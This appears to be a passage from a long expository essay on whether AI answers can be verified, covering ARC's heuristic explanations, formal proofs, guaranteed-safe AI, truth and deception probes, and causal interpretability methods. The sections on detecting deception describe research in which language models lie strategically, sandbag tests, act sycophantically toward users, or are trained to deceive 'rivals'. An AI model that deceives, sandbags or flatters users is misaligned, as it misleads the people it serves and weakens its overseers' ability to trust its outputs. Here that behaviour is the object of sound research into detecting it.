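The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, decided that proofs were the wrong goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including those that make no difference in practice. Proving that something has no structure is also very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are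 zeros, although everyone expects it because nothing seems to favour one digit over another.

ARC wants to use this second kind of reasoning deliberately. A heuristic explanation accounts for the structure people have found and assumes that the rest behaves like noise. Its conclusion is defeasible, meaning it may have to change when someone points out more structure. For a Max-of-K model, a heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, because it could assume that most small errors cancel.

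In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete aim of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers. The MLPs they studied had random weights, as networks do before training, and the inputs came from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve).

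The average output of a single ReLU neuron is simple to calculate. Suppose the neuron has two independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their weights are 3 and 4. The weighted sum is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU applied to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so this neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating the average from a hundred sampled inputs would take more work and be less accurate.

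Deeper layers are harder because sums of ReLU outputs are no longer exactly Gaussian. The method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, which are the means, the covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and ignores terms beyond a chosen order.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. The advantage was especially large for rare events. Random sampling with N inputs is nearly useless for estimating a probability far below 1/N, because the event will probably never occur in the sample. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the new method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695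 with a typical error of under 30 per cent. It did less well in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

This procedure computes every number from the weights and the known distribution of inputs, without observing what the network does. It resembles a deduction in that respect, but it doesn't prove anything about a given network's average output because it doesn't bound the terms it ignores. The theorem Wu and colleagues proved about its accuracy concerns the squared error averaged over random choices of weights, so a few wide networks could have a large error even though most will have a small one.

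ARC's example of a defeasible explanation shows that a careful estimate based on the mechanism can still be wrong. A circuit of logic gates takes eight inputs. Its final gate is an OR, and an OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three quarters of the time, so the best first guess is 75 per cent. Someone then notices a pattern in the NOT gates, which raises the estimate to about 78 per cent. Finally, someone notices that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa, which makes one half the exact negation of the other. The circuit therefore outputs "true" for all 256 inputs. This last explanation is a proof, whereas the earlier ones were reasonable given what people had noticed but left out some of the circuit's structure.

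Trained networks probably have a lot of such structure, since training changes the weights specifically to produce certain outputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would extend the result to trained networks, is still to come, and ARC expects it to be much harder. The approach also requires a mathematical description of the inputs. This is possible for board games or simulated environments, but nobody has a formula for the questions people ask about geography.

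If the method did work for trained models, it would mainly strengthen the first view. ARC proposes to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is low enough. That estimate would still be a probability, but because it would come from the weights and not from a track record, it could cover rare failures that no test had produced.

### What a proof about a network leaves open

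A proof establishes what its specification states, which may differ from what people want to know. For ACAS Xu, engineers had to choose what distance counts as "far enough". The theorem also concerns the numbers the network receives, so if a sensor reports the wrong distance, the aircraft can crash even when the network's advice satisfies the theorem.

For Max-of-K, the specification leaves nothing out, since the largest number in a list depends only on the list. For "Austin", a specification of the correct answer would have to include a table of states and their capitals. Suppose that somebody proved that a language model agrees with the table for every wording of the question. If Texas then moved its capital to Houston, the theorem would still hold and the answer would be false. The proof connects the model to the table, and only experience connects the table to Texas. The person at the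 screen would gain little from it anyway, because if she trusted the table, she could look up the capital herself. (Mathematical answers that software can check line by line are a different matter.)

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), before anyone was verifying networks of this kind. He distinguished algorithms, which are abstract and suited to proof, from programs that run on physical machines. He argued that a machine's behavior depends on cause and effect, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that no proof could guarantee, even in principle, what a program will do when a computer runs it.

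Neural networks are an example of this gap, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round every result to a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the rules of their competition for this reason. Earlier contests allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another produced a "counterexample" to it, and the judges could in principle have had to accept both. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and its input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. The organisers admit that in very close cases the verdict can still depend on numerical details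 of how the computer runs the network.

Fetzer is right that a theorem about a function becomes a claim about a machine only if we add the premise that the machine computes the function. But the theorem is still better evidence than an ordinary track record. Rounding follows mathematical rules, so a proof can account for it, and Gross and colleagues include a separate part in their proofs to do so. The hardware could still fail, or the verifier could have a bug. A conclusion that follows from several premises is at least as probable as all of them being true together. If there were one chance in a million that the machine or the verifier had gone wrong, the user of a proved result could be 99.9999 per cent confident that the property held on that occasion. A truth detector runs on similar hardware and so has similar risks of hardware failure, in addition to its own errors.

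The most serious practical obstacle is scale. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. The ACAS Xu networks had 300 ReLUs each, while large language models have billions of weights. Understanding the mechanism was supposed to make large networks easier to verify, but researchers do not fully understand even some very small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* includes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

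### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers accept these difficulties but still think AI developers should aim for proofs. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the best-known proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

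They answer the objection about specifications by including a model of the world in the proof. For ACAS Xu, this would mean proving something about the aircraft's path as well as the system's advice, under explicit assumptions about sensor errors and how intruders fly. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the world model can include many uncertainties. The same reply applies to Fetzer, since a world model can include the failure rate of a chip.

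This is an improvement because it puts the assumptions in writing, where engineers can test them separately. But it does not solve Hume's problem. The accuracy of the world model is an empirical question, so the guarantee is only as good as the evidence that the model is accurate. That evidence can be excellent for a model of an aircraft's motion. It is hard to see what would play the same role for a system that answers questions on any subject, since a world model that covered every subject would have to contain the answers.

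Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that a powerful AI could search for the proofs instead of people. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because a small, simple program could check its proofs, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. They also suggested that AI systems could automate interpretability by extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code that is easier to verify.

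The reply works only where a reasonably short proof exists. If Gross and colleagues are right about noise, many properties of large networks may have no such proof for even a more capable searcher to find. Rewriting the network as code avoids this problem because the code need not reproduce the noise. Developers would then deploy the code in place of the network, so they would need a proof about the code but would not need to prove that it resembles the network. Interpretability would help produce the code, but the proof would hold even if the researchers had misread the network.

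## Whether a truth signal inside a model tracks truth or something that coincides with it

Without a proof, a user has to rely on how the detector did on other answers. That record is a good guide only if the score responds to truth. The score might instead respond to something that coincided with truth in the tests, such as being widely believed. It would then mislead the user when the two differ, as when an answer is widely believed but false.

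### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify statements as true or false using the activations of OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook. Their 6,084 short labelled statements covered six subjects, such as cities, animals and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned more than facts about particular subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their best probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

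They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had classified 81 to 83 per cent of ordinary scientific statements correctly got only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones right, which is worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have got about 18 per cent, so the word did affect these probes, but far too little. Adding the positive versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

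Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives the two sentences scores of p⁺ and p⁻, the penalty for the pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the scores add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the sentences is true. The second is small when one score is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate, and did slightly better than the models' own answers.

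When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, the penalty was low but the accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The probes had mostly learned to recognise which sentence contained the negation. In one layer, the average score was 0.968 for positive sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. A pair with exactly these scores has a penalty of about 0.001, whichever sentence is true. Burns and colleagues had included a step meant to stop the probe from using grammatical form, but it didn't work here.

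Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a more hopeful result in 2023, that linear probes could separate true statements from false ones across different topics and sentence structures. A linear probe's coefficients define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers began to speak of a "truth direction".

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that how well a probe handles negation depends on the layer it is trained on. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on the first kind of sentence and had an AUROC near 0 on the second. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same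 pattern, because it would give "Paris" and "Australia" a low score with or without the "not". From the middle layers onwards, probes trained in the same way handled negation well.

This doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had read the last few layers of their model. They also used more varied sentences and a more complicated probe, so it is hard to know which difference mattered.

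### Many properties fit the same labels

Levinstein and Herrmann also made a conceptual objection. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, which excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or that a minimum wage of $15 an hour would increase unemployment. But disputed claims are where truth is most likely to differ from what textbooks contain or what most people believe. On the statements that remain, such as "Austin is the capital of Texas", a probe that detected "true and commonly believed", "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" or "accepted by the scientific community" would do about as well as one that detected truth.

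Researchers can rule out some of these rivals with better data, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that they cannot rule out all of them and still label the sentences correctly. If the labels include a popular mistake, a probe for popular belief will match them better than a probe for truth. One of the datasets, for example, labeled as true the claim that humans have five senses.

The problem remains when a probe is trained without labels. Every sentence is either "true and commonly believed" or "false or not commonly believed", so the probabilities of these two cases add up to 1. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" could therefore satisfy the first term of the penalty as well as one that tracked truth.

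The objection shows only that a rival property could explain a probe's success. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves think that a language model may well track truth, because this would help it predict text. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given probe has found truth or a rival property.

### Detecting deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported the strongest positive result in 2025, using probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. According to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), they gave a model either an honest or a deceptive instruction, inserted a random true fact as its response, and trained the probe to predict which instruction the model had received. On new cases of strategic deception, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues,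 2026) uses tests from this and two earlier projects, covering insider trading, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and lying while playing a role. In these tests, the models wrote their own responses.

The probes did well on real deception even though no response in the training data was a lie. But the training data cannot separate "this response is deceptive" from "this situation involves deception", and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that their probe responded partly to the situation.

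Jayabahu used a similar procedure in a small experiment where the inserted responses made no claim that could be false. The probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.95 on new wordings. This shows that a probe can detect an instruction to lie without detecting lies. It does not establish that the same thing explains the result for strategic deception, which came from other models and data.

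To separate the two, researchers need cases where a model disobeys its instruction. Suppose a model lies at rate h when it has an honest instruction and at rate d when it has a deceptive one, and that each instruction is equally common. The labels "told to lie" and "lied" then agree in a share of cases equal to

½[(1 − h) + d].

In one of Jayabahu's tests, h was 0 and d was 0.89, so the labels agreed in 94.5 per cent of cases. If they agree in 99 per cent of cases, a researcher needs about 2,500 cases to expect 25 in which they differ. If the model always obeys, the labels will not differ however many cases the researcher collects.

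### How far a truth direction carries over

Ying and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They used statements that were true or false by definition, by logic, as matters of empirical fact, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and worked well on the other four. They also worked on most of the deception tests. Another property could explain these results only if it coincided with truth in all of these cases, which rules out many of the simpler candidates.

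Two further datasets did not fit the pattern. The first tested for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match, they counted the new answer as a lie. For the second dataset, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements went against this request, so they counted as lies.

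Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these datasets, so they evidently followed neither literal truth nor honesty in the researchers' sense. For the dishonest character, where the labels were the reverse of literal truth, a probe that followed literal truth should have scored close to 0, and one that followed honesty close to 1.

A linear probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues concluded that the model has general truth directions and that probes trained on narrow data had missed them. Their "truthfulness spectrum" hypothesis is that these directions exist alongside others that work for only one or a few kinds of truth. They supported it by removing the general directions from the activations and training new probes on one kind of statement at a time.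 These probes were accurate on their own kind and close to chance on the rest.

The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general representation of truth than it looks. The probe had to score true statements above false ones for ordinary statements, but false above true for the dishonest character, so it wasn't tracking literal truth in both cases. It may just have combined several signals to fit the labels. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for another of their results. When they added truth directions to a smaller model's activations, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, but the general one slightly reduced it.

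They also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly whether a probe will carry over. If **a** and **b** are the coefficients of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, the measure is

**a**ᵀΣ**b** / √(**a**ᵀΣ**a** · **b**ᵀΣ**b**).

The measure is the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the test data. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets. But one of the two probes has to be trained on labelled examples of the new kind of data, so researchers can use the measure to explain a failure they have already found but not to predict one on a kind of deception they have never labelled.

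Poulis and colleagues tested a different limit, the amount of work needed to judge a statement. Probes trained on single facts carried over to pairs of facts but did much worse on counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Training on a simpler counting task did not help much. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Harder statements were also longer, which may partly explain the lower scores. The Dallas question requires an intermediate step but not a count or a calculation, so it is unclear from these results whether a probe would handle it as well as pairs of facts or as poorly as counting and arithmetic.

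The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction in some layers was almost at right angles to the direction for the statement alone. Probes trained without the question then lost accuracy in certain layers. But adding the question made probes trained on arithmetic better at judging simple facts.

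### Statements that are neither true nor false to a model

A probe with two labels must also label statements about which the model has learned nothing as "true" or "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added a third label, "neither". They wrote sentences with made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. In tests on 16 models, probes trained with only the labels "true" and "false" often confidently gave the made-up statements one of those labels, even though the researchers had added a procedure that let the probes abstain.

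Their own method trains a separate detector for each of the three labels, reads every token, not only the last, and combines the results. It was more accurate than the two-label probes and carried over better to new subjects. If falsehood were just the opposite of truth inside a model, the directions for the "true" and "false" detectors should have been exactly opposite, but they were not.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object that the usual labels reflect human knowledge rather than what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but Bissau might never have appeared in a model's training data. In that case, training a probe to mark the sentence "false" confuses the truth with the model's own assessment.

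Every statement with the third label, "neither," contains made-up names, so a detector that responded only to strange names would also do well on that label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that researchers should check the method on more natural examples of things a model doesn't know.

### A game in which truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu designed a controlled game to study one property that a probe might track instead of truth. In each round, the model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links the letters to 0 and 1 changes every round, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting a particular letter.

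The two labels are the true bit, which is the secret itself, and the prescribed answer, which is the bit the model is supposed to report. If the secret is 1, the prescribed answer is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival.

Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on rounds with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. In those rounds, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on the same activations and labels and would have the same coefficients, so nothing in the training data determines which of the two properties the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

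In rounds with rivals, the two labels are always opposites. For either label, AUROC compares the same pairs of rounds, one with a true bit of 1 and one with a true bit of 0. Switching from truth to the prescribed answer reverses which round should score higher, so every correctly ranked pair becomes an incorrect one and vice versa. If ties count as half, it follows that

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

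For example, suppose two rounds with a true bit of 1 score 0.4 and 0.2, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.9 and 0.3. There are four ways to pair a round from the first group with one from the second, and the first group's round scores higher in only one of them (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit in each round, so its AUROC is 0.75. This follows from the labels and needs no experiment.

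Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it gave a false answer to every rival in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe trained on rounds with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth across three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on rounds with both allies and rivals and using the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same test rounds, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had stopped representing the true bit.

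For this second probe to work, the activations must have contained information about the true bit beyond the prescribed answer and whether the user was a rival. A linear probe gives each signal a single coefficient, so it could not have worked by adding up those two signals alone. The prescribed answer would need a positive coefficient to rank rounds with allies correctly and a negative one to rank rounds with rivals correctly. The second probe was also not just the first one with its sign reversed.

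A related experiment shows why testing on unseen examples isn't enough. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, with no special training, 15 versions of written instructions to deceive rivals. For one version, two probes correctly classified every unseen round with an ally. One had trained on rounds with that version and the other on rounds with a standard version. On the same set of rounds with rivals, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth and the second had 0.986. This gap isn't very surprising, because each probe had 4,096 coefficients but only about 350 training examples, and many sets of coefficients can fit that little data perfectly.

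Even with perfect aliasing, a probe trained on rounds with allies does not always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models in the study had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the secret was. Probes trained on their rounds with allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth in rounds with rivals. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the AUROCs of about 0.37 that two other research groups found for deception probes.

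The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not test the probes with equal numbers. So the experiment shows that the true bit was still recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The task was also artificial, with one-letter answers.

A more serious problem is that the instructions state the secret bit, so the second probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model has to work the bit out. One prompt gives queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and sets the bit to 1 if P has fewer items than Q. A probe trained on both kinds of rounds did no better than chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version,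 so the main result still depends on the easier task.

When Jayabahu applied probes trained on both kinds of rounds in the original game to the version with queues, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes trained on the new version reached 1.000, so the information was present in the model. The mixed training data had ruled out the possibility that the probes tracked the prescribed answer instead of truth, but they still did not track truth across tasks.

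### Which test cases separate truth from its rivals

Varied data can eliminate a rival property only where the property and truth differ, so a million more rounds with allies would not have helped anyone decide whether Jayabahu's probe measured the true bit or the prescribed answer. For the imaginary detector, a useful test would include cases like these:

| Rival property | A case that separates it from truth |
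|---|---|
| The city and the state belong together | "The capital of Texas is not Austin" |
| Many people believe it | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" |
| The user agrees with it | A user says the capital is Houston, and the model agrees |
| The instructions ask for it | The model obeys an instruction to name the wrong capital |
| The names are familiar | A true statement about a little-known capital |

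Passing all of these tests would be good evidence, but no finite set of tests can rule out every rival. Let S be the set of test cases, and let T(x) be 1 if statement x is true and 0 if it is false. Define a rival property R that equals T(x) for every x in S and 1 − T(x) for every other statement. A detector for R would pass every test and be wrong about everything else. Adding more cases to S would rule out R, but another rival could be defined in the same way from the larger set.

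R itself is not a serious concern, because a linear probe can detect only what a model's activations encode in a suitable form, and training gives a model no reason to encode a researcher's list of test cases. The more serious rivals are properties that a model has some use for, such as what the user believes or what the instructions ask for. There may not be many of these, and varied tests can eliminate several at once. But nobody has a complete list of what a large model encodes, and researchers have found the known rivals mainly by thinking of them and building a test. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible, but warn that it may still not cover new kinds of deception.

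A detector that seems to track truth may instead track what the people who labelled the data believe, and this possibility is especially hard to rule out. Testing for it requires a statement the labellers are wrong about, but they would give that statement the wrong label. Researchers can avoid this problem in arithmetic, where a computer can supply the labels. But success in arithmetic would not show that the detector tracks truth rather than popular belief on questions about capital cities.

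A rival property can reverse what a probe's reading means. In Jayabahu's rounds with rivals, a high score from the probe trained on allies was strong evidence that the true bit was 0. The person at the screen can rule out some rival properties by reading the prompt about Dallas, since it contains no "not", no instruction to lie and no opinion from a user. But she cannot tell from the prompt whether "Austin" is a common mistake, because a widespread error about a state she didn't know would look the same to her as a widely known fact.

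## Whether experiments can establish which mechanism a model uses

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so researchers who want to know how the model reached its answer have to change something inside it and see what happens. Lindsey and colleagues' "California" experiment did this for the Dallas prompt, but it did not reveal the whole mechanism, because the model also has a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. How much more experiments can establish depends on how often different mechanisms give the same results and on how much a researcher wants to claim.

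### Why intervening is better evidence than observing

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't bring one on. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the basic idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. The right way is an intervention, which changes C from outside and affects E only through C. It need not be a human action. A drop in air pressure isn't an intervention on the needle, because it affects the weather without going through the needle. Pushing the needle is an intervention, and it leaves the weather unchanged.

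A probe's test results can show a correlation between a model's activations and its answer even if the answer doesn't depend on those activations. This can happen because the prompt affects both, much as air pressure affects both a barometer's needle and the weather. Changing the activations while keeping the prompt fixed shows whether the answer depends on them.

One of the most informative ways to do this is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the new values come from a run on a different input. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The base prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The donor prompt replaced "John gave" with "Mary gave", so its correct continuation was "John". The researchers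 ran the donor prompt and recorded the outputs of certain attention heads at the last word. They then ran the base prompt, replaced the same heads' outputs with the recorded ones, and checked whether the model now preferred "John".

With the best set of three heads, the model preferred the donor's answer for 90.5 per cent of 2,048 pairs of prompts. The figure was at most 46.6 per cent with any pair of heads and at most 7.3 per cent with any single head. This is strong evidence that the three heads carry the information about which name to give, because the hypothesis predicted which new answer the model would prefer, not just that its output would change.

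Damaging a component is much less informative. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small model choose between two capital cities and set the activations of 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This drop alone could not show whether the selected neurons stored facts about capitals. When Yavuz instead gave them their values from other capital questions, the preference hardly moved. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Setting them to zero had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on.

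### Several mechanisms can pass the same test

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that need an intermediate step, like the one about Dallas. One led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons while the model processed a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and inserted them while it processed the longer one. The model then answered "Simba". Across three models, this procedure made the answer begin with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases, but never did so with random neurons.

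Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. So a researcher who found one of these subsets could not conclude that it was *the* set of neurons responsible. (Some of the effect was plain disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer.)

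Two sufficient subsets might still be parts of one mechanism with some redundancy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a deeper ambiguity in networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested its circuits by removing everything outside each one, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

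They next tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation to every neuron in it. On average, about 536 different sets of labels fitted each circuit. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only activations above 1.5. The labels of later neurons have to fit that choice, which eliminates some combinations but can leave many others.

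Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They looked for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps and tested each match with interchange interventions. They scored each match by the share of interventions that had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100 per cent means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, and both scored 100 per cent, with 159 ways of mapping them onto its neurons.

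The median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced this ambiguity, perhaps because it left the network with less spare capacity.

It is hard to draw conclusions about "Austin" from these numbers. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases in which rival explanations could predict different results. Researchers can test a language model on far more varied inputs, which could rule out many explanations, but a language model also has vastly more parts from which to build them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should explain why.

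The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits implemented identical functions in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, choosing between the circuits may mostly mean choosing which parts to include in a diagram. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies circuits that people submit as evidence, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. In that case, submitting one could mean making a claim that conflicts with another circuit.

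### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to let people predict and control the model. A dispute over one method for finding interpretable variables was partly about this point. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how the model works. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still predicted the model's behaviour and let people manipulate it.

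The reply is convincing when the rival explanations make the same predictions about every possible observation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are equivalent in this way, though they describe the world differently, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

Two explanations of a neural network may fit every case researchers have tested but differ on other cases. For example, a model might answer "Austin" to the Dallas prompt because it memorised a phrase or because it goes through an intermediate step, Texas. These explanations predict different results when someone swaps in the "California" features, and they may also differ on a small town that rarely appears in the training text. The difference matters to someone deciding how far to trust the model on other towns, but not to someone who only wants to control its answer to the Dallas prompt.

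However, many useful claims don't require a unique explanation. For example, the claim that the "Texas" step contributes to the answer could be true under every explanation that survives testing, even if those explanations disagree about the rest of the network. An experiment may be able to establish a limited claim like this.

### What it costs to certify a claim

He and colleagues worked out when a finite experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism, and how many trials it needs. An example of such a claim is "some set of at most three heads succeeds in more than 90 per cent of interchange interventions". Let θ be the model's actual mechanism, and let θ′ stand for any mechanism that would make the claim false. An experiment can tell θ from θ′ only if some available kind of trial gives its outcomes with different probabilities under the two. The information distance from θ to the nearest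 mechanism that falsifies the claim is

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ].

Here a is a kind of trial, wₐ is the share of trials of that kind, and Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of its outcomes under θ. The KL term is the average natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio that one such trial provides in favour of θ over θ′. The minimum picks out the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from the real one, and the maximum chooses the best mixture of trials for distinguishing it. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that no single θ′ may reach.)

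A certificate with permitted error α is a rule for deciding when to stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that the rule ever asserts it must be no more than α, however long the experiment runs. He and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that a claim can have a useful certificate exactly when D* is greater than zero. Any certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually then needs, on average, at least

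ln(1/α) / D* trials.

Likelihood ratios explain the formula. With an α of 0.05, the evidence has to favour the claim by about 20 to 1 over every mechanism that would falsify it. Each trial adds about D* to the natural logarithm of the ratio against the nearest such mechanism. Since ln 20 is about 3, a D* of 0.01 means at least about 300 trials are needed.

An α of one in a million requires at least about 1,400 trials. Each further tenfold reduction in α adds only about 230 to that minimum, so strong evidence can require fairly few trials. But no finite number of trials brings α to zero. The first view is therefore right about experiments of this kind, although the remaining error can be small enough for almost any practical purpose.

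This limit comes from sampling. If a claim concerns a short, fixed list of prompts, researchers can remove the sampling error by testing every prompt, as He and colleagues did with their 2,048 pairs for GPT-2 small. The probability that a certified claim is false is not α, because it depends on what share of the tested claims are true, just as the reliability of a detector's "true" verdict depends on the base rate.

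The value of D* depends heavily on how close a claim is to being false. In one model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, the best pair of heads succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, and certifying that some pair succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time takes at least about 69 trials. In GPT-2 small itself, the best set of three succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, and the corresponding claim takes at least about 21,000 trials. The certificates produced by He and colleagues took a median of 391 trials for the first claim and 93,916 for the second. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold makes the number of trials needed about four times as large.

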